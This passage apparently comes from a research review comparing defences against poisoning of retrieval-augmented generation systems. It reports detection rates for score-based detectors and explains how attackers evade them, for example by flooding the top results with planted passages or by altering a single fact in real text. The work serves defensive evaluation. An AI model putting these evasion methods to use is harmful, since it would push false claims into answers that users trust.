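The judge's verdicts should also be read with some caution. In a check of 100 answers, it agreed with human readers in 64 of the 69 cases where it gave a definite verdict on endorsement, but it was uncertain about another 26. It was also uncertain about ten of TrustRAG's 100 answers to the one-passage HotpotQA test, so there could be more than 11 successes.

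An answer that avoids the false claim isn't necessarily useful. For 147 of 200 unattacked HotpotQA questions, the judge couldn't decide whether TrustRAG's answer was correct, compared with 80 for the undefended system. Dahal and Xiong therefore draw no conclusion about whether TrustRAG keeps its answers accurate, though the accuracy losses in the 2025 benchmark suggest that it often doesn't.

The samples are small, and each group of ten questions shares its planted passages, so the questions aren't fully independent. For TrustRAG on HotpotQA with one planted passage, the 95% confidence interval for *N* runs from −12 to 13 percentage points. Dahal and Xiong also adapted the defences to run in a common program, and say these versions are not exact reproductions. Because of an early bug, the program saved only the first line of RobustRAG's final answers. Fixing it raised the count of apparent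 attack successes on HotpotQA from 23 to 60 with one planted passage, and from 26 to 91 with five.

### One planted passage or five

Dahal and Xiong also tested simple detectors that use only the retriever's scores for the five passages. One measures the gap between the scores, and another measures their spread. When either exceeds its threshold, the system declines to answer. They set the thresholds on unattacked questions for a false positive rate of 1%.

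With one planted passage on HotpotQA, each of the two detectors caught 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim. With five planted passages, neither detector caught any of the 96 such answers. On Natural Questions, the gap detector caught 32 of 64 with one planted passage and one of 92 with five.

A planted passage usually matches the question much better than the genuine ones do. If four genuine passages score between 0.50 and 0.60 and a planted one scores 0.90, the gap is obvious. But if planted passages fill the top five, they may all score about 0.90, leaving no gap to measure. On HotpotQA, the attacker's passages filled the top five for every question.

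A different threshold would not have solved this. The AUROC of both detectors fell from 0.999 to 0.46, and even at an FPR of 20%, neither caught more than four of the 96. A third detector, based on the lowest of the five scores, had an AUROC of 0.000 with five planted passages, so it ranked poisoned results as less suspicious than clean ones almost every time. Reversing its rule would have separated the two nearly perfectly, but Dahal and Xiong chose not to because that would have adjusted the detector to an attack they had already seen.

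The results were much the same when Mistral 7B wrote the answers. The gap detector caught 78 of 80 cases with one planted passage on HotpotQA and none of the 100 cases with five.

In all 96 successful attacks with five poisoned passages on HotpotQA, at least one of the passages was enough on its own to make the model give the attacker's answer. The others helped mainly by pushing out the honest passages, which also hid the attack from the score detectors.

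TrustRAG's first stage, by contrast, is better suited to groups of planted passages than to a single one. TrustRAG's good result against one planted passage probably comes more from the later stage, in which the model uses its internal knowledge.

### Making attacks more expensive

A defence can be worth having even if a determined attacker can get past it. An attacker who has to leave out the question, vary the wording and match the length of genuine text has more work to do and may succeed less often. Attackers who simply run published code will not make these changes.

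Some of Kumar and Sahaym's results support this reply. When the attacker's five passages began with the question, an average of 4.79 of them reached the top five, compared with 2.40 when the question was left out. RAGDefender removed a smaller share of the passages that lacked the question (59.6% instead of 71.4%), but fewer of them got past it (0.97 per question instead of 1.37), so the attacker would have done better to leave the question in. Dropping the question did help the attacker against TrustRAG, but an average of only 0.36 planted passages per question got through.

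On the medical collection, removing the question from the poisoned passages and matching their length to that of clean text made them almost undetectable, but only 18% of them still reached the top ten results.

However, the extra work can be small. In another test, Kumar and Sahaym took real passages, changed only the fact that the attacker cared about, and adjusted the length. Their own detector missed 94.8% of these on Natural Questions and all of them on the medical collection, and the retriever still fetched 86.2% and 95.8% respectively. Legal documents were harder to imitate. The detector missed 49.7% of the altered versions, and the retriever fetched 75.7%. An attacker who could try up to 500 versions of each passage against the detector got 97.7% of the passages past it.

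Reducing the number of poisoned passages retrieved may also do little to hinder the attacker, since a single one was often enough in Dahal and Xiong's tests. And because the defence runs on every question, it discards legitimate passages and makes answers less accurate even when nobody is attacking.

To judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile, an operator needs to know how often the whole attack still succeeds after the attacker adapts. Kumar and Sahaym propose counting an evasion only if the retriever still fetches the altered passage and the passage still contains the false claim. This is stricter than counting every passage that gets past a filter, but it doesn't cover the system's final answer. They checked final answers only for passages that had not been altered to avoid detection, and they used a language model with only 0.5 billion parameters.

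Combining defences might make attacks harder still, because the score detectors catch a single planted passage but miss five, while TrustRAG's first stage is good at catching five. Neither preprint tested such a combination, and an attacker might still get through with two or three differently worded passages.
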